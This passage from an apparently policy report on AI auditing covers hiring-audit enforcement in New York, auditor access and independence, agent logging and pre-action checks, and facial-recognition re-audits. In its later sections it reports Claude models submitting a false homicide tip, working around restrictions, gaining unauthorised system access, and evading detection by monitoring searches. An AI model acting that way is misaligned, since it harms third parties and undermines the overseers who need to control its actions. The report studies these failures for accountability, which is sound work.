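DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals matter because the first two concern employers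 that do not appear on any published list.

### Stricter enforcement in 2026

Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become DCWP's commissioner. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The alert names algorithmic decision-making as one of the agency's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

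DCWP can fine an employer up to 500 dollars for a first violation and between 500 and 1,500 dollars for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to 546,500 dollars. But Gerchick and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action under the law, and Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found such actions to be rare. While enforcement remained rare, most employers had little financial reason to comply.

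Better enforcement would make more audits public and probably remove the worst of them, such as those based on random numbers. It would not make auditors test positions separately or use the employer's actual cut-off score, because the law does not require either. Gerchick and colleagues propose that future laws include a central public register, a permanent archive of old audits, a standard format that software can read, and tests for a wider range of protected groups.

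### The case for flawed audits

The law's defenders can argue that even poor audits were better than the earlier lack of disclosure. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports the view that the law was a significant step towards regulating technology in employment, even though compliance was low and nobody checked what employers disclosed. Other legislatures were considering similar rules at the time.

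There is good evidence that the audits produced useful data. Because employers had to publish them, Gerchick and colleagues could assemble a public dataset, measure how much information was missing and work out which rules had failed. The Comptroller's staff could compare their own reading of 32 companies' audits with the city's only because those audits were public. More than half of the audits disclosed a ratio below 0.8. Outsiders would probably never have seen these ratios otherwise, and a journalist or lawyer could use one as a starting point for questions.

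The evidence that publishing audits puts pressure on employers is weaker. Published criticism pushed DCWP to promise better procedures, but neither Gerchick and colleagues nor the accounts of the Comptroller's audit identify an employer that changed its tool because of a published ratio, or an applicant who got a second chance. The pressure also fell on the wrong companies. The 32 companies were reviewed because they had published an audit, while those that had published nothing escaped attention. If this continues, employers will learn that posting an audit is riskier than deciding that the law doesn't apply to them.

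The strongest evidence about hiring software came from a vendor's voluntary disclosure, not from the law. Bommasani and colleagues found the 82 positions because pymetrics shared its records, which included the applicant's race and the position for each decision. They fear that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing records, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

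## Do auditors have enough access and independence?

Few auditors receive records like those pymetrics chose to share. Most have to work with what a company offers, what a law requires it to disclose, or what they can learn by testing the system from outside.

### Queries, internals and documents

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send queries to a system and see its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal calculations and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as code, training data, documents and the developer's test results, and can include help from staff.

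| Access | What the auditor can do | What it could establish about the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Change an input and compare the answers | The late payment lowered the estimate from 0.55 to 0.25 |
| Model internals | Study how the model calculates its estimate and search for inputs that make it fail | How the model treats late payments in general |
| Documents, logs and staff | Compare records with the facts and ask people what they did | The payment was someone else's, and Officer 16 did not check |

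The lender's model worked properly, so its internals would reveal little about this refusal.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Queries provide concrete evidence about the system, work on any type of model and let the auditor test situations that have not yet occurred. They are also less likely to cause a leak than deeper access is. Casper and colleagues would accept most of this, but they think auditors need more than black-box access.

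Their main reason is that queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. Suppose an auditor submits 300 randomly chosen applications and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be 1 per cent, because there is about a 5 per cent chance of this result at that rate (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A lender with 10,000 applications a year would then make about 100 wrong decisions. More queries would let the auditor rule out lower error rates, but only for applications like those tested. A company that knows the test questions can also train its model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

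Access to a system's internals makes the search for failures more efficient. In a neural network, the auditor can calculate how much a tiny change in each input would alter the output, and so find the changes most likely to cause a failure. An auditor who can only query the system has to estimate this, using at least one query per input. That is easy for a loan application with 20 inputs but very slow for a photograph with a million pixels. Retraining the system can also expose abilities that its developer tried to remove. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which retraining a language model on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid its safety measures.

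Access to a model's internals may also help auditors show that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A thousand queries without pandering would not rule it out on the next one. But if the auditor cannot train any classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Karvonen and colleagues found that tools of this kind are still unreliable. The case for white-box access is therefore stronger when an auditor is looking for rare failures than when someone disputes a particular decision.

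Access to code alone can also be insufficient for an audit. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the roughly 615,000 lines of recommendation code that the social network X has published. They worked backwards from the posts that users see to find what had put them there, and reached 13 dead ends, where code in use depended on a model, list or setting that X had not released. For example, the published code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user does not follow by 0.75, but the live system may use a different number. X also withheld the instructions and weights of Grok, the language model that helps to label and rank posts.

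While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The audit of X partly supports Google's claim, since the code left important questions open. But an auditor would need more internal material to answer them, and tests from outside might show that X favours certain posts but not why.

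### When another organisation holds the evidence

Even full access to one organisation may not be enough, because its suppliers may hold records the auditor needs. For example, a lender may have to account for refusing a loan when the fact that explains the refusal is in a supplier's log. If the lender bought its model, another company holds the training data and test results. The lender could require its suppliers by contract to keep such records and give them to an auditor, but it has to do so before anything goes wrong.

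A pilot programme in Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme mainly for older people, shows how hard it can be to assemble the evidence. Since January 2026, the pilot, called WISeR, has required patients in six states to get advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired six companies to review the requests with the help of AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked for the contracts, any audits, and any tests of the software for accuracy or bias, and sued in March to get them. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more in October.

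The records show that the programme had serious administrative problems. Contractors were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix, which covers Washington state, denied more than it approved. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors. One had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Another had sent no decision letters, though it replied that the fault was technical and had not affected the clinical reviews. CMS told Virtix that some of its letters were blank or incomplete and that its pattern of denials raised questions.

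The records do not establish that the AI made wrong decisions. Doctors reported patients in pain while they waited, but Hanson notes that the letters do not show whether anyone lost necessary care. CMS created the programme to stop wasteful treatment, so it expected some denials. To find out which were wrong, an auditor would need the software's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the medical file for each request. EFF lists contracts, status reports and a guide to auditing the contractors among the documents it received, but no results of accuracy or bias tests, so it is unclear whether such tests exist.

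Even who makes the decisions in Medicare's WISeR programme is disputed. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) quotes CMS as saying that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for certain claims to the contractors. An engineer at one contractor told Think Global Health that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the software differs little from older text-analysis tools. When the magazine asked the contractors for data on denials, two referred it to CMS, which did not answer.

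EFF claims in its lawsuit that the approval rate in Texas was 62 per cent at first and 84 per cent after human review. If so, reviewers approved about 58 per cent of the requests that the first stage had not (22 of every 38). That would suggest that the reviewers did more than confirm the software's output, but also that the first stage delayed many requests that deserved approval.

The contractors also have a financial interest in refusing requests, because they earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. One consultant suggested to Think Global Health that this share could be 20 per cent. On that assumption, refusing a 5,000-dollar procedure would earn a contractor 1,000 dollars, and approving it nothing. CMS lowers the payments of contractors with poor quality scores, but EFF found that the reduction is only 5 to 10 per cent, which would still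 leave at least 900 dollars. The contractor loses the whole payment if the patient wins an appeal, but this is a deterrent only if patients appeal, and a blank letter gives them little to base an appeal on.

### The Minab school strike

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

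Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. This leaves open whether Claude played a part.

To find out what caused the mistake, an investigator would need the intelligence on the building and its date, a record of what Maven displayed, any questions put to Claude and its answers, and the approvals by military staff. The company that trained the model may hold none of these. The investigator would also need to know what the person who approved the strike saw and how long they had to check it. Until the Pentagon publishes its evidence or lets an independent investigator see it, outsiders cannot tell whether the AI,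 the intelligence or the people using them caused the mistake.

### Security, privacy and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A thief who copied a powerful model could run it without its safeguards, and every auditor with a copy is another target. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported two notable security incidents of its own in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models.

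Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can study a model without taking a copy. Auditors could run their tests through software the developer provides, while the model stays on the developer's servers. The software would need careful design, because an auditor could reconstruct the model from some combinations of results. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. Auditors who leak information could be punished under contracts and professional rules, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

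Privacy can limit what an organisation tells the person affected. Record P-7731 contains a stranger's date of birth and city, which the lender should not send to the applicant. The lender can say that the record belongs to someone else, and an auditor bound by confidentiality can confirm this by comparing both files. To test many decisions, auditors could write and check their analysis on invented data, then have the company run it on the real records and return only the totals.

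Trade secret claims are the hardest to assess, because an outsider cannot judge whether information deserves protection without seeing it. Under the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the refused phone contract, a data protection authority or court examines the information and decides how much of it the person may see. National law cannot decide in advance that the trade secret always takes priority.

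In the loan case, an authority might let the lender keep its model's exact weights confidential but order it to disclose the late payment and where it came from. Knowing who paid late would not help a competitor build a better model. But the procedure starts with one person's request and concerns that person's data, so a researcher cannot use it to compare thousands of refusals. The authority also needs staff who can judge whether a claim of secrecy is justified.

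### Auditors inside AI companies

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, as far as the public knew, most outside audits of the leading AI systems had been limited to black-box access. Some developers have since given auditors much deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that auditors must work inside a company while it develops a model, because tests of the finished product come too late to catch harm from a model that the company already uses internally. Such tests also miss faults in the company's own monitoring, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

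METR's work with Anthropic shows how access has grown. To review the company's February 2026 risk report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Dmytro Sizov reports for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

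OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's promise.

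These auditors mainly study whether powerful models could cause serious harm. Their access does not help someone refused by a lender, an employer or a Medicare contractor, even if the software involved uses one of those models.

### Who chooses the auditor and who can block the report

An auditor with excellent access may still be unable to publish its findings. The audit arrangements differ most in how much control the company has over publication.

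| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pymetrics and university researchers | Application records, until the end of 2025 | No right to edit, restrict or veto, but the researchers had to protect proprietary information |
| Anthropic and METR's embedded team | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
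| Anthropic and METR's November assessment | Extensive non-public data | Could redact any non-public information |
| OpenAI and its embedded assessors | Within an agreed scope, for a limited time | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The agreement with pymetrics allowed Bommasani and colleagues to publish their unfavorable findings. Pymetrics had funded the earlier, more reassuring study of seven models. The difference in findings does not show that funding influenced the earlier result, because the two studies addressed different questions.

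METR has also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts the company's judgement that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An auditor who needed Anthropic's approval to publish might have had to leave out the point about the threshold.

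Redactions can still prevent readers from checking an auditor's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but only another auditor with the same access could test whether it supports the conclusions. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Disclosing these limits is better than only saying that an independent organisation carried out a review.

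Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But even an auditor who takes no money from a company needs its permission for access, and in all of these cases the company decided whether to admit outsiders and on what terms. An assessor on a six-week pilot may hope for a longer one, and a company that dislikes a report can choose a different assessor next time. Companies that expect bad results may never invite anyone. Casper and colleagues warn that, without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to limit access.

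Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the state's new act as the first in the country to do so. The act does not cover an ordinary lender or its data supplier. Even for the developers it covers, requiring an audit will achieve little if the company can choose a lenient auditor or define what counts as passing, much as Europe's largest online platforms propose the benchmarks for their own audits.

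## Do records stop AI agents from acting wrongly?

An audit can come too late to undo a wrongful action, even when the records are complete. A lender can reverse a loan refusal after an audit, but nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it. This problem becomes more common when an AI system takes actions instead of producing a score.

The lender's model returns a number, which a rule or a loan officer turns into a decision. An agent may search files, look up an address and fill in a form within one task, and each step depends on the results of earlier ones. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) points out that a sequence of individually permitted actions can produce a result nobody authorised. For example, an agent that may read confidential files and email customers could send a customer confidential information.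 An agent also acts on authority that others have given it, and may pass some of that authority on to other agents. The people its actions affect may not know that an agent was involved.

### A file sent to the wrong person

Suppose the refused applicant complains. An employee of the lender asks an AI assistant to send the complaint file, which includes bank statements, to Jan Novak, who reviews complaints. The assistant finds the file and hands the job to a second agent that handles email. That agent finds two people called Jan Novak in the contacts, the reviewer and an estate agent outside the company, and picks the estate agent.

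A filter blocks the first message because it quotes an account number. The mail agent rewrites the message and asks the employee for approval. The employee sees the question "Send complaint file to Jan Novak?" and clicks yes. The estate agent receives a link to the file and rings the lender the next morning.

The developers' trace of the task might look like this:

| Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
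| 10:02:11 | File search | 1 result |
| 10:02:15 | Contact search | 2 results |
| 10:02:19 | Send message | Error |
| 10:02:31 | Request approval | Approved |
| 10:02:40 | Send message | Success |

A trace of an agent sending an email helps a developer find out whether the tools work or why the task took half a minute. "Success" in the trace means only that the mail server accepted the message. Many traces also store the address and the attachment. But Shi and DiFranzo (2026) note in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient, which policy permitted it, whether it contained private data, or who can retract it.

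To investigate the mistake, the lender needs a log that answers more questions:

| Question | What the log must contain | What it would show here |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The full address, the version of the file and any failed attempts | The estate agent got a link to the whole file, after a filter had blocked one message |
| Who authorised it? | The original request, each handover between agents, the approver and the exact prompt they saw | The employee approved a name, not an address |
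| Under which policy? | Each rule the software checked, its version and the result | The filter looked for account numbers, and no rule covered outside recipients |
| On what information? | The search results and the one the agent used | The agent had two matches and did not ask which was right |
| Who can undo it? | Whether the action is reversible, who can reverse it and how soon they must act | An administrator can disable the link, but this helps only until someone downloads the file |

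*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a log that would cover most of this. Each entry links the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the information the agent consulted, the software versions, and the person or agent that delegated the task. The approval field includes the approval prompt, which in this case explains why a careful employee could have clicked yes. The lender would have to add a field for who can reverse the action, since none of the eight records it.

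Keeping these facts in separate fields also makes them easier to find. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on artificial workloads. A search of the structured records for policy decisions returned only relevant entries, but when they searched the same kind of material as plain text, only 1.3 per cent of the results were relevant. Their full system added 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes to each event. Like other tamper-evident logs, it cannot reveal an action that never reached it.

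Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of the record because it varies between versions, raises privacy concerns, and the provider may forbid customers to store it. Other guidance for developers recommends recording it, including plans the agent rejected. Since stated reasoning often omits what influenced a model, an investigator should treat it as a lead and rely on the search results and commands for proof.

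### Five properties of an auditable agent

Nian and colleagues set out five properties that an agent's records need before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict:

- Action recoverability: the record contains enough detail to reconstruct each action that matters. "Send message: success" fails because it omits the address.
- Lifecycle coverage: the record includes retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handovers. Without the blocked message, the lender's agent would seem to have completed the task without trouble.
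- Policy checkability: an auditor can tell from the record whether the agent followed a given rule.
- Responsibility attribution: the record links the action to everyone in the chain, from the employee to the mail agent.
- Evidence integrity: an auditor can detect later changes. The strongest level adds a digital signature to a hash chain, so that an outsider can check the record without trusting the lender's systems.

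Regulators and standards bodies in several countries are moving towards a similar principle, that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did, both during a task and afterwards. Usually, developers build the logging, the organisation using the agent configures and protects it, and whoever coordinates several agents keeps their records consistent. If the mail agent belonged to another company, the lender could easily end up with an incomplete record.

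Nian and colleagues present three sets of measurements to show that current agents fall short and could do better. In the first, a scanner examined six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. Security problems are only indirect evidence about records, but an attacker who controls a tool may also be able to corrupt what it reports.

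For the second, they placed a checkpoint between an agent's decision to use a tool and the tool. The checkpoint can allow a call, block it or hold it for a person to review, and it signs a record of each decision. It blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to respond.

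These results show that such a checkpoint is practical, but not how well it would protect the lender. Even for attacks like those in the test, 48 successes out of 48 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 6 per cent. False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If an agent makes 40 legitimate calls and each has an independent 1.2 per cent chance of being stopped, about 38 per cent of tasks will hit at least one false alarm:

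1 − 0.988⁴⁰ ≈ 0.38

The third set of measurements concerns missing logs. Nian and colleagues hid a faint statistical signature in each agent's choice of words, then tried to identify from the final text which agent had written each part. With four to six agents, they attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text fragments correctly. In a harder test with every agent's identity removed, attribution accuracy was only 21 to 24 per cent, though the methods they compared it with reached at most about 4 per cent. The technique might show which of the lender's agents wrote the email, but not whether it broke a rule.

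All three sets of measurements come from tools the researchers built themselves, and none comes from a complete audit of a working agent. They also cover only rules that software can check mechanically, such as "this tool requires prior approval", and not rules that require judgement, such as one against revealing anything that could identify a customer.

### What developers disclose

Shi and DiFranzo examined what outsiders can learn about these safeguards. They collected 63 public documents about agents and recorded how clearly each one described certain functions. Forty-six of the documents were research papers, and the rest were mainly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

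| Function | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 |
| Traces of what it did | 37 | 23 |
| A checkpoint before consequential actions | 6 | 40 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

The only clear account of how to challenge an action came from general work on contestable AI, not from a document about a particular agent. Many documents mentioned human review but not when it took place, or "validation" but not whether the checker was separate from the agent. This separation matters because a second copy of the same model, given the same contacts list, might well choose the same wrong Jan Novak.

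The study cannot show how many agents have these safeguards. Companies may have controls they don't publish, and researchers writing about an agent's abilities have little reason to discuss complaints. One person did most of the coding, and no independent second coder checked it. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative. The study does support their narrower conclusion that the public can learn much more about what agents do than about who can stop them or repair the damage.

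Shi and DiFranzo worry that detailed traces can become a substitute for accountability. A lender could keep a perfect log and still leave an applicant whose bank statements went astray with no notice and nobody to contact. They propose giving affected people an identifier for the action, which those people could use to challenge it without access to the internal log.

### Checking first or reconstructing later

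Some researchers would put most of the effort into checking actions before they run. A log might deter an employee who expects a manager to read it, but it is unlikely to make an agent notice that it has the wrong address. A check can prevent the mistake even if neither the agent nor the employee has noticed it.

Tallam's design checks each action against the whole chain of delegation. If an employee instructs an assistant and the assistant instructs a mail agent, the mail agent may do only what all three have permission to do:

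effective authority = employee's permissions ∩ assistant's permissions ∩ mail agent's permissions

The symbol ∩ means "only what appears in every set". Suppose the employee and the mail agent may send files to anyone, but the assistant may send them only to colleagues. The mail agent can then send this file only to colleagues, so the software blocks the message to the estate agent. The check can also depend on earlier steps, for example by forbidding outside messages once an agent has read a confidential file. Besides allowing or blocking an action, the check can pause it, narrow the agent's permissions or refer the matter to a person.

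But somebody has to think of the rule beforehand. A ban on outside recipients would not have helped if both Jan Novaks had worked for the lender. Tallam has measured only the core of the design, which reached each decision in a few millionths of a second, and has not tested the whole system with working agents.

Asking a person to approve every action doesn't solve the problem either, because people who see constant prompts stop reading them. Shi and DiFranzo propose asking for approval only when an action is uncertain, hard to reverse or likely to affect other people, and showing the approver exactly what it would do. A prompt such as "Send 14 pages of bank statements to an address outside the company?" would probably have made the employee look again.

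Those who stress reconstruction reply that checks will miss some wrongful actions, and that an organisation then has to find out what went wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues have in mind cases such as a coding agent that deletes a company's live database, or two companies that dispute whether one company's agent had authority to instruct the other's. A check that has already failed cannot settle such a dispute. The lender also needs records to find out whether the mail agent has confused other people who share a name, and to write a better rule.

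Nian and colleagues argue that one checkpoint can both control an agent's actions and record them. The checkpoint needs the address, the file, the applicable rule and any approval to decide whether to allow the message. An investigator will later want much the same facts, so the checkpoint can save them as it decides. They add that blocked actions still need an explanation and allowed ones a trace.

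This reply is persuasive about cost, since an organisation that pays for the check gets most of the record with it. But the check and the record also share weaknesses. The checkpoint neither checks nor records an action that bypasses it. In the tests by Nian and colleagues, the checkpoint recorded which agent made the call but not the full chain of delegation behind it. And if the rule is bad, the checkpoint will allow a harmful action, however well it records it.

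The right balance between records and checks therefore depends on the action. A log may be enough when an agent edits a draft that someone can restore. When an agent sends bank statements, a check beforehand is worth far more than any record of where they went. Shi and DiFranzo similarly argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs before it runs.

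### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, shows what records can do in practice. It describes cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged that the cases had minimal real-world effect.

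In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The page did not describe a suspect.

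Anthropic's records contained the task, the instructions and the text of the tip, which covered several of the questions an investigator would ask. The instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions. But as the report acknowledges, they "did not rule out form submissions". Software could easily have checked compliance with a ban on submitting forms, but not with the rule against destructive submissions, because whether a false tip counts as "destructive" is a matter of judgement. The records therefore point to a fault in the instructions as well as in the model's behaviour.

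The records were much less useful for noticing the tip in time. Claude submitted it on 18 July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in their own records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Both organisations had therefore held a record of the false tip for more than two months without noticing it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

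A spam filter, not an audit, kept the tip from reaching the investigators. If it had got through, detectives might have spent weeks on an invented witness before anyone at Anthropic read the log. The police statement independently confirms the main facts of this case. For most of the other cases, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's assessment, because the report withholds the organisations' names and some details to protect their systems.

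Most of the behaviour in the report is what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. In another case Fortune describes, the model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step. Anthropic says it is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches actions like these.

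### Finding an incident among millions of records

Anthropic's earlier investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), shows why a record can go unnoticed for so long. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic considers these incidents significantly more serious than the ones it reported in October.

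Anthropic found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a test. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August because they were gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months.

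Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. A person spending one minute on each would need about 80 working years, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Rediscovering known incidents is a sensible test, but it is weak evidence that a search would find unfamiliar ones, and a Claude model may share the blind spots of the Claude models it reviews. Anthropic published these results on 9 September, almost three weeks before it found the police tip. The tip was less serious, so it does not contradict the results, but it shows that a large search for one type of wrongful action can miss another.

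Anthropic has also begun to check actions as they happen. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes software that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The software then blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This could have cut short the security incidents. It was not designed for a case like the police tip, where Anthropic had given Claude internet access on purpose and the harm came from what the model typed into a form.

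## Do audit findings lead to correction and repair?

Software that blocks harmful actions does not help people the system has already harmed. When auditors find a fault in a system that is in use, someone has to fix it, then find the people it affected and put things right for them. An organisation can fix the fault without ever looking for the people it affected.

### Gender Shades and the re-audit

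In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three products that classified faces as male or female, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). They used photographs of members of parliament, with similar numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. All three products made the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. Security researchers who find a software flaw similarly tell the maker before they tell the public, so that the maker can respond first. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

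In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
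| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

The companies named in 2018 did better than Amazon and Kairos, but without 2017 figures for those two, it is hard to say why. If Amazon's gap had been 55 points in 2017, it would have closed by more than IBM's or Microsoft's without anyone naming Amazon. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose the two companies at random. They picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so Kairos already knew about the problem.

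Other evidence suggests the audit had an effect. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their new versions. Error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points for women with darker skin, the group the audit had drawn attention to, and hardly changed for men with lighter skin. The companies may have planned some improvements anyway, but it is unlikely that all three independently fixed this weakness within about six months.

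The re-audit was also a useful check on the companies' claims. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for women with darker skin, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only results with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent. The improvement was also limited to one task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

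The new versions did nothing for people whom the old ones had misclassified. These companies sell to developers, who build the software into their own products, so the companies may not know who those people are. IBM's attempt to improve its data created a new problem, because the company collected photographs from the website Flickr without asking the people in them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

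Amsterdam's welfare department tried to find the faults in its system before relying on it. Caseworkers check each application for benefits and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts how, in 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to flag fewer people than the caseworkers did and to be right more often.

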